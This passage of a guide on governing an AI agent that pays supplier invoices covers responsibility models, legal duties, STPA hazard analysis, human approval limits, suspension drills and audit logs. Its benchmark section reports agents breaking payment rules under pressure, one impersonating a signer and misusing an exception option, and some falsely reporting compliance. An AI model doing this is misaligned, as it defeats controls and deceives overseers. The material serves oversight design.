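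An auditor can use responsibility modelling to look for such weaknesses before anything fails. The method comes from research on systems made up of people, organisations and machines. Greenwood and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems*, define a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state while conforming to organisational, social and cultural norms. The modeller draws each responsibility, the person or organisation that holds it, and the information and physical resources they need to fulfil it. Including the resources is the main improvement on RACI. *Information requirements for enterprise systems* (2012), which uses the same kind of model, adds that people find it easy to talk about their own and others' responsibilities, so the interviews needed to build the model needn't be difficult.

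Greenwood and Sommerville tried the method on a British company of about 30 people that ran a monitoring system for an oil and gas firm. The company was thinking of moving the system from its own data centre to Amazon's cloud. After interviewing six members of staff, they drew one model of the existing arrangement and one of the proposed one. In both, the support manager had to resolve customers' problems on time, but in the second he would depend on Amazon's support service and other resources outside his control. A RACI matrix could have missed this difference, because his name could have been in the same box before and after the move.

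They then checked the dependencies between organisations against a list of keywords, each naming a way something can go wrong, and found 14 risks. An auditor could use the same keywords to check how the duty to stop the invoice agent could fail.

| Keyword | What could go wrong when someone has to stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Early | The clerk acts on a false alarm and suppliers wait for their money |
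| Late | The fault begins on Friday night and the clerk sees it on Monday |
| Never | The clerk and the engineer each assume that the other has done it |
| Incapable | The clerk tries, but her login can't disable the service account |
| Insufficient | The account is off, but payments already at the bank still go out |
| Impaired | She disables the wrong account and stops a reporting script |
| Changes | IT replaces the login system and the written procedure no longer works |

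For each row, the auditor notes what would cause the problem, its consequences, and how likely and serious it is. For several of these rows, a drill in which the clerk actually disables the account is enough.

The evidence for the method is modest. Greenwood and Sommerville couldn't speak to the company's suppliers or customers, and they don't report whether the 14 risks came true or whether another method would have found them. *What's my role?* (2024) adapts the idea to AI in safety-critical systems, for use during development or after an accident, and acknowledges that no established method exists for its analysis of responsibilities. But trying the keywords takes only an afternoon, and the company can judge the results for itself.

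### Who has authority over the agent's design

Suppose the engineer changes "€5,000" to "€50,000" in the agent's instructions. If no other system enforces the limit, the agent may start paying most of the 800 large invoices that used to go to the clerk. The engineer has more influence over payments than anyone in the accounts department, despite never having released one.

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes recording this kind of authority explicitly, by stating who writes or approves the agent's objective, who sets the boundaries of its possible actions, and who controls the records it consults to check whether it may act. Each entry uses the same format as any other authority, listing the actor, the action, its object, the scope and the basis, such as a policy or a delegation. At the invoice company, the person who controls the records could be whoever maintains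 a table of approved suppliers, since a new row in that table may let the agent pay a new company.

Shariff adds a measure of how far documented authority differs from practice. In his example, company policy requires a regional sales director to approve discounts above 10%. The previous director has moved to another job, but the sales teams still take difficult cases to him. An agent set up only from the roles recorded in the sales software could follow the written policy without reflecting how the company makes decisions in practice. Shariff would look for such cases by comparing the official approver with the person who actually decided in a sample of past decisions, analysing who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff.

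Changes to the agent's instructions are easy to sample. The auditor takes the last ten and checks for an approval from the head of accounts payable dated before each change took effect. If she approved only six beforehand, the other four bypassed the person accountable for them. The auditor can then ask whether the engineer ignored the rule or the head was unavailable to approve the changes.

Shariff would treat a measurement as valid only after someone from the business had confirmed that the policy is current, someone technical had confirmed that the records are complete, and someone from compliance or audit had confirmed that the proposed use of the result is proportionate. This is sensible, though slow for a company with fifty agents. Shariff acknowledges that analysing who emails whom also raises privacy problems. He hasn't tested any of these instruments but plans a pilot. The three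 questions about the agent's design are useful even without the score.

### When AI assists, decides or directs

People who work beside an AI system may have to answer for its output without having chosen it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 such workers in the United States: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the study calls management, which includes two crew members at a chain. All had used their system regularly for at least three months. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The first author labelled the transcripts with 102 codes, and a second person who independently coded part of the material agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then compared who made each important decision, who could contest it, who had to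 explain it and who bore the consequences.

They found three arrangements. In healthcare, the AI assisted a doctor, for example by flagging possible findings on a scan, and the doctor made the final decision and answered for it. The doctors wanted to know when the system was likely to be wrong. One radiologist wanted it to warn that image quality might limit its search for a bleed.

In finance, the software was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell the customers. One employee described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologise. Others knew of customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical event or natural disaster, but the system gave staff few ways to take this into account. Staff wanted reasons they could pass on to customers and a way to correct a case.

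In the management group, the AI assigned shifts or stations, or gave recommendations that everyone was expected to follow. A recruiting director said that choosing something other than the recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". These workers cared less about explanations of single decisions than about patterns, such as why the same colleague always got the same station.

Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes that the AI system now partly or wholly decides. The bank staff were the clearest example. The study's sample was small. Each arrangement also came from a different sector, so some of what the study attributes to the AI's role may reflect differences between doctors, bankers and other workers. Many of the systems, which included scheduling and rule-based software, wouldn't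 count as AI agents.

At the invoice company, the same clerk could be in all three positions in one morning. The agent assists her when it finds the order for a large invoice. It is an arbiter when a supplier calls to ask why it hasn't paid €1,840. It becomes a manager if it also decides which invoices she handles first. Lee and colleagues recommend asking, before deployment, where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what that person will need. To answer the supplier, the clerk needs to see which orders the agent found and why the invoice is still waiting, and she needs the power to fix the problem. If the company won't give her that power, it should refer the supplier to someone who has it.

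### How blame reaches someone who couldn't have prevented the harm

In the earlier example, the clerk paid the €12,000 invoice after the agent had changed the supplier's account number. Her screen showed the supplier's name and the amount, both correct. She was the last person to handle the payment, and the log shows her login on it. When the money disappears, anyone who starts with the log will find her before they find whoever left the agent with a tool for editing bank details.

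The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who gets the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. It also recounts Elish's analysis of the crash of Air France flight 447. Nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. Similarly, if an office's payment system worked to specification and the agent did what its tools allowed, the clerk's approval may be the only step anybody can call a mistake.

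Experiments suggest that people do judge this way, at least sometimes. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants assigned more responsibility for a bad outcome to a person who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI system left some participants all six and others only four, two or one. The number of options did not change how responsible participants held the AI or its developer.

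Other results differ. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed a human, a group and a robot roughly equally. It also describes a psychological model in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether someone had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. An investigator at the invoice company could record whether each person had both. The clerk had an obligation to check the payment, but she had the capacity to notice the new account number only if she had a reason to look it up. A warning on her screen would have given her that reason, even if she had clicked it away.

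The investigator should also do this for the people who set up the arrangement, including those who never appear in the log. Someone decided what the clerk's screen would show, and someone accepted the agent's access to bank details or failed to check it. The head of accounts payable still owes the finance director an explanation, even if the clerk did nothing wrong.

### What the law requires and what regulators only advise

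The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, but its main duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. A bank that used a system like HADA to decide on consumer loans would probably have these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include matching and paying suppliers' invoices.

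Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how it works, and suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs that it generates automatically, as far as the deployer controls them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise
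- inform workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace

Naming a responsible person in a RACI matrix isn't enough to meet the EU AI Act's oversight duty, which covers much of what the matrix leaves out. The provider has to build a high-risk system so that it records events automatically (Article 12) and people can oversee, override and stop it (Article 14). A company that builds a high-risk agent and puts it into service under its own name generally has to meet the duties of both provider and deployer.

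None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until then, the Act doesn't require even the bank to keep its system's logs for six months, though other laws may. Bookkeeping and tax rules generally require companies to keep invoices and accounting entries for years, but those records needn't show which tool calls led to a payment.

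Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. On accountability, it recommends dividing responsibilities clearly within the organisation and with outside suppliers, and defining the points at which a person has to approve an action. Following the framework is voluntary, but Singapore's ordinary law still applies to the harm a company's agent causes.

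The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which is binding on British financial firms, predates AI agents and doesn't mention them. Under it, each senior manager has a statement of the activities they are responsible for. Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA act against a senior manager personally if it proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened, and that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The FCA's examples of good practice on AI registers, by contrast, create no new duties.

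If the invoice company were a British bank and its agent's payments broke a regulatory requirement, a matrix with a senior manager's name in the A column would help the FCA show that she was responsible for the activity. The matrix would do little to show that she had taken reasonable steps. She would need evidence of those steps, such as her decisions on changes to the agent's instructions, the results of a drill in which somebody stopped the agent, and what she did about the problems that came up.

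## Choosing controls and testing whether they can work

Naming someone in the responsibility matrix doesn't stop a wrong payment, so the company also needs controls. The map shows where they are needed. The company can remove tools the agent doesn't need, such as the one for editing bank details. The "release payment" tool is harder to control because the agent needs it up to 9,200 times a month. The company has to work out which payments would do harm and block only those.

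### Six ways a payment can go wrong

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find the circumstances in which an ordinary command causes harm. It suits agents because the invoice agent can pay a thief while every program involved works as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) follows the method's handbook in dividing the work into four steps, which at the invoice company might look like this:

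1. List the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is money that goes to a thief. The matching hazard is a payment to an account that the supplier doesn't own.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The agent tells the payment system to pay, the payment system tells the bank, and each returns a status message. The clerk can disable the agent, and the engineer can change its instructions.
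3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. For each unsafe command, work out what could bring it about.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities. Four apply directly to a single payment. The other two are that an action lasts too long or too short a time. They don't apply to a single payment order, which takes effect at one moment, but they do apply to the agent's permission to pay and to a batch of invoices.

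| "Release payment" is... | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The agent leaves an invoice in the mailbox until it is overdue | Every invoice leads to a payment or a handover to the clerk within two working days |
| Incorrect | The agent pays twice, or pays the wrong amount | The payment system rejects any payment that doesn't match a posted, unpaid invoice |
| Mistimed | The agent pays the day after an account number changed | The payment system holds payments to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier |
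| In the wrong sequence | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The payment system requires a goods receipt first |
| Prolonged (permission) | The agent goes on paying for hours after a fault begins | The payment system suspends the agent when its hourly total passes a set amount |
| Stopped early (batch) | Someone disables the agent after 30 of 50 invoices | The accounts show the state of each invoice, so the clerk can finish without paying twice |

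The fourth step often shows where a requirement has to be enforced. Suppose the payment system accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, so the agent receives a time-out message and tries again. Telling the agent never to pay twice wouldn't help, because the message suggests that the first payment failed. Only the payment system has the information needed to reject the second one.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to agents by starting with the people affected. They ask what each person values and count harm to it as a loss. Suppliers value prompt payment, so late payment is a loss. A company that thought only about fraud might have left out the first row of the table.

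STPA produces a lot of material to review. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework*, a small system with 20 commands can yield 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. At that ratio, the invoice agent's four tools that change something would yield 16 unsafe commands and 64 scenarios, which two people could discuss in a day or two. For a larger agent, the company would have to start with the actions it graded as most harmful. STPA also gives no probabilities, and it can miss a command that nobody included in the drawing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool, including the software around the model and the engineer on call, and found hazards such as a report sent out with unresolved validation errors. The invoice company's drawing should likewise include whoever can raise the payment limit.

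### What each kind of control can stop

| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn access | Any use of the tool through this login | The same change through another tool or login |
| Fixed limit | Any single payment above €5,000 | Three payments of €4,000 |
| Rule check before execution | A payment without an order or a goods receipt | A false invoice that satisfies every rule |
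| Human approval | Oddities that no rule describes | Anything the reviewer can't see or doesn't look at |
| Monitoring | Further losses, once someone acts on the alarm | Payments made before the alarm, and errors that look normal |
| Suspension | Further actions by the agent | Payments already at the bank |
| Reversal | Wrong entries, and some wrong payments | Money that a thief has moved on |

It makes sense to work down this list in order, because the controls near the top cost little to run and don't depend on anyone's attention. Each control also misses some cases that the next has to catch. A limit per payment doesn't stop split invoices, but adding a weekly limit of €5,000 per supplier on unreviewed payments would send the second part to the clerk. It would also send her legitimate invoices from suppliers who bill several times a week.

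The harm monitoring can prevent depends on how often it runs. An agent that handles 9,200 payments over 21 eight-hour working days processes about 55 an hour. A fault that begins just after a check can affect about 55 payments before the next one if checks are hourly, and about 440 if they are daily.

A rule check is a program that receives the agent's proposed tool call and decides whether to pass it on. Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers. The checker always blocks some sequences of calls, requires others, allows some without asking, and refers some to a person. For the invoice agent, it might block payment to an unconfirmed account, require a handover when no order exists, allow a small payment that matches an order and a goods receipt, and refer the first payment to any new supplier. Doshi and colleagues insist that something independent of the agent enforce the rules. So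 far they have tested the idea only in a formal model of a calendar agent, where the analysis quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules and found none, within the limits of the search, when the rules were in place.

The checker also needs the right facts. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, note that many company policies depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed or whether the agent first read a certain record. A checker can't tell this from any single value in a tool call. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied actions that look legitimate but break a policy because of facts the agent can't see. Across 600 runs with five leading models, a checker with access to those facts did substantially better than one that inspected only the content. For example, if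 the legal department keeps its list of disputed suppliers in a spreadsheet, an invoice agent and its checker won't hold back payments to those suppliers until one of them has access to the list.

### Framed autonomy, and where to put the frame

The manifesto's idea of framed autonomy, in which an agent decides freely within set limits, helps decide how much the rules should prescribe. These limits, called the frame, can apply to one type of agent, a process or the whole organisation. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish an operational frame, which prescribes steps, from a normative frame, which defines what must or must not happen. In their example, an agent has to reject late student assignments. Under an operational frame, it must look up the student's name and ID, record them, and then send an email. A normative frame could replace those steps with a single rule that the agent must not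 delete a rejected assignment without informing the student, and let the agent choose the order of the work.

The invoice company could replace a page of instructions about matching with the rule "Never pay an invoice without an order unless the clerk has approved it." This lets the agent choose how to search for an order with swapped digits. The shorter rule is also easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether each payment has an order or an approval.

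The manifesto leaves open how to enforce a frame. In its design, framing restricts agents through their knowledge and goals, and an agent consults the frame as it reasons. The manifesto also mentions central systems that enforce some rules themselves, and global spending limits that become local limits for each agent. For an agent built on a language model, these arrangements differ greatly in strength. A rule in the prompt is one part of the model's input, so the model may still produce a call that breaks it. A payment system that enforces a €5,000 limit rejects a call to pay €12,000, whatever the model's input contained.

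Many rules are too vague for a payment system to check, so some of the frame has to stay in the prompt. Calvanese and colleagues list both writing frames and enforcing them on large organisations' data as unsolved research problems.

### How often agents break rules they have read

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when they can finish a task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacks an approval. Its 97 scenarios were set in seven invented organisations. The approvers were away, so an agent that followed the rule had to stop and report. The researchers varied where the rule appeared and whether the surrounding software pushed the agent to finish, with an instruction at the start and up to six reminders when it stopped.

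| | Rule in an internal document | Same rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| No push to finish | 32.2% of runs broke it | 4.7% |
| Push to finish | 43.6% | 8.5% |

The figures are averages over 12 models with openly available weights: gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, Muse Glimmer 30B, three sizes of Gemma 4, two Qwen 3.8 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, and GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash. Results varied widely between models. When the rule was in a document and the model was pushed to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and every scenario was designed to tempt the model into breaking a rule, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would break rules in ordinary work.

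The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule's text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the tool rejected the signature. After the second reminder, it noted that an exception option was meant for payments the bank had returned, but used it anyway to release the money.

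That run also shows how an external control can fail. The tool enforced the signature rule but included an exception option that bypassed it. Such options were the most common route to a violation in a sample of 178 violations classified by an AI judge. In about a third of that sample, the agent's final report falsely claimed compliance, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that it followed the rules. The invoice company should therefore remove emergency options from the agent's login, repeat important rules in the instructions as well as the manual, and avoid telling the agent that it must finish no matter what.

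Breaches of procedure are easier to miss, because the result can still look right. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agents reached the correct outcome in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but in only 13.8% of all runs did they also follow the required procedure, such as telling a customer that a complaint had to be confirmed in writing. GLM-5.1 did both in 21.7% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 20.8%, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-plus in 15.0% each, DeepSeek-V4-flash in 13.3%, Qwen3.5-plus in 8.3% and GPT-4o-mini in 2.5%. All seven are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because another language model did much of the grading and agreed with an expert on 88% of the runs used to develop it.

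In the normal set-up, the agent prepared a draft and the surrounding software submitted it only after the customer had confirmed the details. Yu and colleagues also scored GPT-5.4 with the power to submit by itself, and the share that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. When they left out the checks on the submission, the share was 18.3%, not significantly different from 20.8%. The enforced step seems to have ensured confirmation but done little to make the agent meet its other duties, so a company needs a separate control for each duty that matters.

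Software can also guide the agent through a procedure. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received all the rules in one prompt with agents whose software tracked the current step. Over 703 customer-support conversations, tracking improved adherence enough that GPT-4o-mini with it did better than the more capable GPT-4o without it. Both models are old, and newer ones may gain less.

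### What 800 approvals a month can catch

The clerk approves 800 large invoices a month. Each takes six minutes, enough time to open the order, the goods receipt and the history of the supplier's bank details. That adds up to 80 hours a month, about half a full-time job. Suppose the finance director lowers the agent's limit from €5,000 to €1,000 to make the process safer. If 35% of invoices exceed €1,000, the clerk would have 3,500 to approve, which would take 350 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs.

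The lower limit reduces the most the agent could pay without review from €46 million a month to €6.5 million. But the extra 270 hours of review would cost €10,800 a month at €40 an hour, and the extra review prevents losses only if the reviewers notice what is wrong. If the company hires nobody and the clerk still has 80 hours, she will have 82 seconds for each invoice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people refuse an agent's dangerous requests. In it, 1,053 programmers, paid as testers, worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check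 blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing to lose. A clerk who knows her suppliers and is accountable for the money may well do better. For the invoice company, the decline over the session is more worrying than the low starting point, because the clerk would face the same kind of repetition, with about 38 invoices a day under the present limit and 167 under the lower one.

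Smaller studies suggest why reviewers miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, one participant checked an order for pizza, garlic puffs and fries by reading the agent's log, which listed all three items although the basket held only two. The researchers then tried several displays and built a new one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach had been reasonable.

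*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident even when they missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Neither study involved invoices, but they give the company a reason to show the clerk the original order and the date of the last change to the bank details, both taken directly from the accounting system, and to keep the agent's summary off the first screen.

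People also approve actions one by one less often as they gain experience with an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run without approving individual actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the share at over 40% by about 750 sessions. The rise may reflect sensible trust in an agent that has done well, or weariness with approving, and the figures don't show which. In Anthropic's later data, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A clerk with 3,500 invoices to approve would probably also soon want to approve them in bulk.

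*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because of such fatigue, referring everything is less safe than referring fewer cases. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 8 of the invoice company's 800 large invoices are wrong and the clerk, spending six minutes on each invoice, catches 6. Under the lower limit, perhaps 20 of the 3,500 invoices are wrong. If she spends 82 seconds on each invoice and catches a quarter of the errors, she finds 5. The company would do more than four times as many reviews and catch one fewer error. Whether this happens depends on how fast her attention drops, which the company can measure.

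### Approving each action or supervising by exception

One reason to have a person approve each action is that they may catch errors nobody foresaw. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to judge an agent's actions while it works, because reviewing only its outputs misses errors and no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions. A person may notice that an invoice for garden furniture looks strange for a software company, even though no rule mentions garden furniture. Approval beforehand also suits irreversible payments.

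Others argue that human reviewers can't keep up with agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can examine, and reviewers start approving by reflex and gradually lose the skill to judge. This can go unnoticed until something fails. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The same document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary.

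An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an approach called "governance by exception". People write limits that software can check, the agent only proposes actions, and a separate program carries out those within the limits. In the article's example, an insurance agent may propose cover for property worth up to £10 million. A £15 million proposal goes to a senior underwriter, who no longer has to review every £2 million case. If she approves it, the program checks that nothing important has changed since the agent made the proposal. An agent that refers too many cases, say more than three an hour, is suspended until someone investigates.

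The article also lists low confidence as a reason to refer a case to a person, but says that language models estimate their own uncertainty poorly, so an agent must stay within its limits even when it reports high confidence. It gives no measurements. It also says that the checks slow every action and that badly chosen thresholds either send people too many cases or fail to send the ones they should see.

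The choice depends largely on whether harmful actions have features that a rule can detect beforehand, as many harmful payments do. The invoice company could refer small invoices to the clerk when the supplier is new, the bank details changed in the last 30 days, the order number is wrong, or several invoices from one supplier fall just below the limit. If these rules select 3% of the 9,200 small invoices, she gets 276 more to check. Adding a random 1%, or 92 invoices, gives her a chance of finding errors that no rule describes. At six minutes per invoice, the two groups take about 37 hours a month, compared with the 270 extra hours under the lower limit.

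A random sample of 92 offers little protection against rare errors. If nine small payments a month are wrong and no rule catches them, the sample has only about a 9% chance of including any of them in a given month. But in the first month it would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects every tenth invoice.

For this company, supervision by exception seems better for small payments, provided that fixed conditions select the exceptions and the agent can't influence them. Individual approval still makes sense for large payments, changes to bank details and changes to the agent's instructions, which are fewer and can do more damage. In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people look harder at a few important decisions, although the plans may also have contained more to object to.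 Where the law requires human oversight, the company must provide it under either arrangement.

A new agent can move from one arrangement to the other in stages. In Koch and Wellbrock's scheme, the agent at first may only read and draft, then prepares actions for a person to confirm, and finally completes narrowly defined standard cases and refers every deviation. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, likewise make each step towards autonomy depend on demonstrated reliability, and keep the option of reversing it. They haven't tested their scheme either, and neither paper establishes how much reliability is enough.

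If the agent prepares 600 payments and the clerk finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.5%. At 9,200 payments a month, a rate of 0.5% would still mean 46 wrong payments. The 0.5% limit holds only if the clerk would have noticed every error. A small difference in accuracy can also greatly affect staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

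### Testing a control before relying on it

A few test calls are enough to check a fixed limit, such as a €5,000 cap on payments. In a test copy of the payment system, an engineer uses the agent's login to request payments of €4,999, €5,000 and €5,001, and the system should reject only the last. She should send the requests herself, because if she asked the agent to overpay and it declined, she would learn about the agent's behaviour but not whether the limit works. She then tries to get around the limit by requesting a payment in another currency, making two payments for one invoice, using the emergency option, and changing the limit itself.

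Each requirement from the STPA table gives at least one such test. The tests should also include legitimate cases, because people will soon make exceptions to a control that blocks good invoices. For example, a payment system that requires a goods receipt before every payment will block invoices for electricity and legal advice, which never have one. Somebody in a hurry may then switch the rule off for everyone.

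Rules that exist only in the prompt need many more trials, because the agent may follow a rule in one trial and break it in the next. To be 95% confident that the agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of cases like those tested, the company needs about 300 trials without a violation. The trials should put the rule in conflict with the task, because an agent with no reason to break a rule will probably follow it.

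An organisation can test human approval by putting faulty invoices into the clerk's queue and blocking them from reaching the bank. She should know that such tests take place, but not when. If she catches 18 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%, so one month's test is of little use unless the result is very bad. Some of the faulty invoices should arrive late in the day, and some should have faults that a reviewer can see only by opening the order or the bank-detail history. If she misses those, the remedy may be a better review screen or fewer invoices to review.

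It is also worth checking whether two controls depend on the same information. The rule check and the clerk both compare the account number on the payment with the supplier's record, so both will approve the payment if a thief has changed that record. A phone call to a number from an old contract doesn't depend on the record, so it adds more protection than a second comparison.

Before the agent goes live, the company should write down which results would make it limit or stop the agent's work. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick, a vice president at the security company eSentire, recommends clear criteria for when to slow down, send work to people or roll back. For the invoice agent, the company might hand all payments above €1,000 back to the clerk after two confirmed wrong payments in a week, and suspend the agent after any payment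 to an unconfirmed account.

### A suspension drill that includes the payment queue

The stop procedure in the agent's register entry also has to work for payments that have already left the agent's control.

| Where the payment is | What can still stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent has posted the invoice but not released payment | Disabling the agent, unless the accounting system pays posted invoices automatically |
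| The payment is waiting in the payment system | The clerk holds the queue |
| The bank has the order but hasn't carried it out | An authorised employee asks the bank to cancel it |
| The money has left | The bank requests its return, which may fail |

A drill should cover all four stages. The company can run it in a test system with 50 harmless invoices, and agree separately with its bank how to cancel a real order:

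1. The agent starts on the invoices. After some payments have entered the queue, an observer tells the clerk that the agent is paying the wrong accounts, and starts a clock.
2. The clerk disables the login and holds the queue, using only the written procedure and her own access rights.
3. The engineer looks for any tool call that succeeded after the login was off. Some systems accept a digital key until it expires, perhaps an hour later, even after someone has disabled the account behind it.
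4. The clerk sorts the 50 invoices into unposted, posted, queued, sent and paid, and compares her list with the test bank's records.
5. She reverses a wrong posting and finds out whom to call at the bank, and until what time of day the bank accepts cancellations.
6. The engineer restarts the agent, and both check that it doesn't pay anything a second time.

At 55 payments an hour, about 18 more payments go through if stopping the agent takes 20 minutes. If that is too many, the payment system can suspend the agent automatically when the hourly total or the number of new accounts passes a limit. The drill should trigger that suspension too, because an alarm that only emails someone won't stop payments if that person is asleep.

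Restarting the agent should be tested as carefully as stopping it. Suppose the agent treats every unread email as new work, and it was interrupted after releasing a payment but before marking the email as read. When it restarts, it will find the same invoice and may pay it again. If the payment system rejects the duplicate, the requirement from the STPA table has held under realistic conditions. If the duplicate goes through, the company has found the fault without losing real money, because the test used test money.

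## Keeping records that an auditor can use

An auditor may examine a real payment eight months after the agent made it, when nobody remembers the invoice and the engineer has changed the agent's instructions twice. She can judge the payment only from what the company and its bank recorded at the time, whereas the clerk in a suspension drill can compare her list with the test bank's records the same afternoon.

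Nian and colleagues start from the verdict she has to reach, and write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the circumstances in which it happened, and ν is whether it complied with a stated policy. The symbol r is the chain of people and components that led to the action, and σ is the protection on the record behind the verdict. A full verdict on the invoice agent might be: "The agent paid €4,300 on 12 March (s), on a second attempt after the payment system had rejected the first (c). This broke the rule on changed bank details (ν). The agent acted on an email and used access rights that an engineer had granted (r). A signed log records this (σ)." The paper has five dimensions because each part needs its own evidence.

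| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record | Share of the needed fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of a run's phases in the record | How much of the run is missing, in steps or time |
| Policy checkability | Can she tell whether it complied? | Share of rules she can decide from the record | Time from a violation until the record reveals it |
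| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused it? | Share of actions with a complete chain of causes | Average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can she trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify the record |

"Responsibility" in the fourth row means having caused something, not having a duty. Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if it reaches a minimum on each of seven of these ten metrics (all the main metrics and the second metrics in the first two rows). They give no guidance on how high the minimums should be, so each company must set its own.

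### Actions, failed attempts and approvals

A log can include every action and still be of little use to an auditor if the entries leave out necessary details. Suppose she needs five fields for each payment: supplier, account number, amount, order number and time. If the log lists all 9,200 small payments but records only the amount and time of each, it covers 100% of the actions and 40% of the fields. She can add up what the agent spent, but she can't see who got the money.

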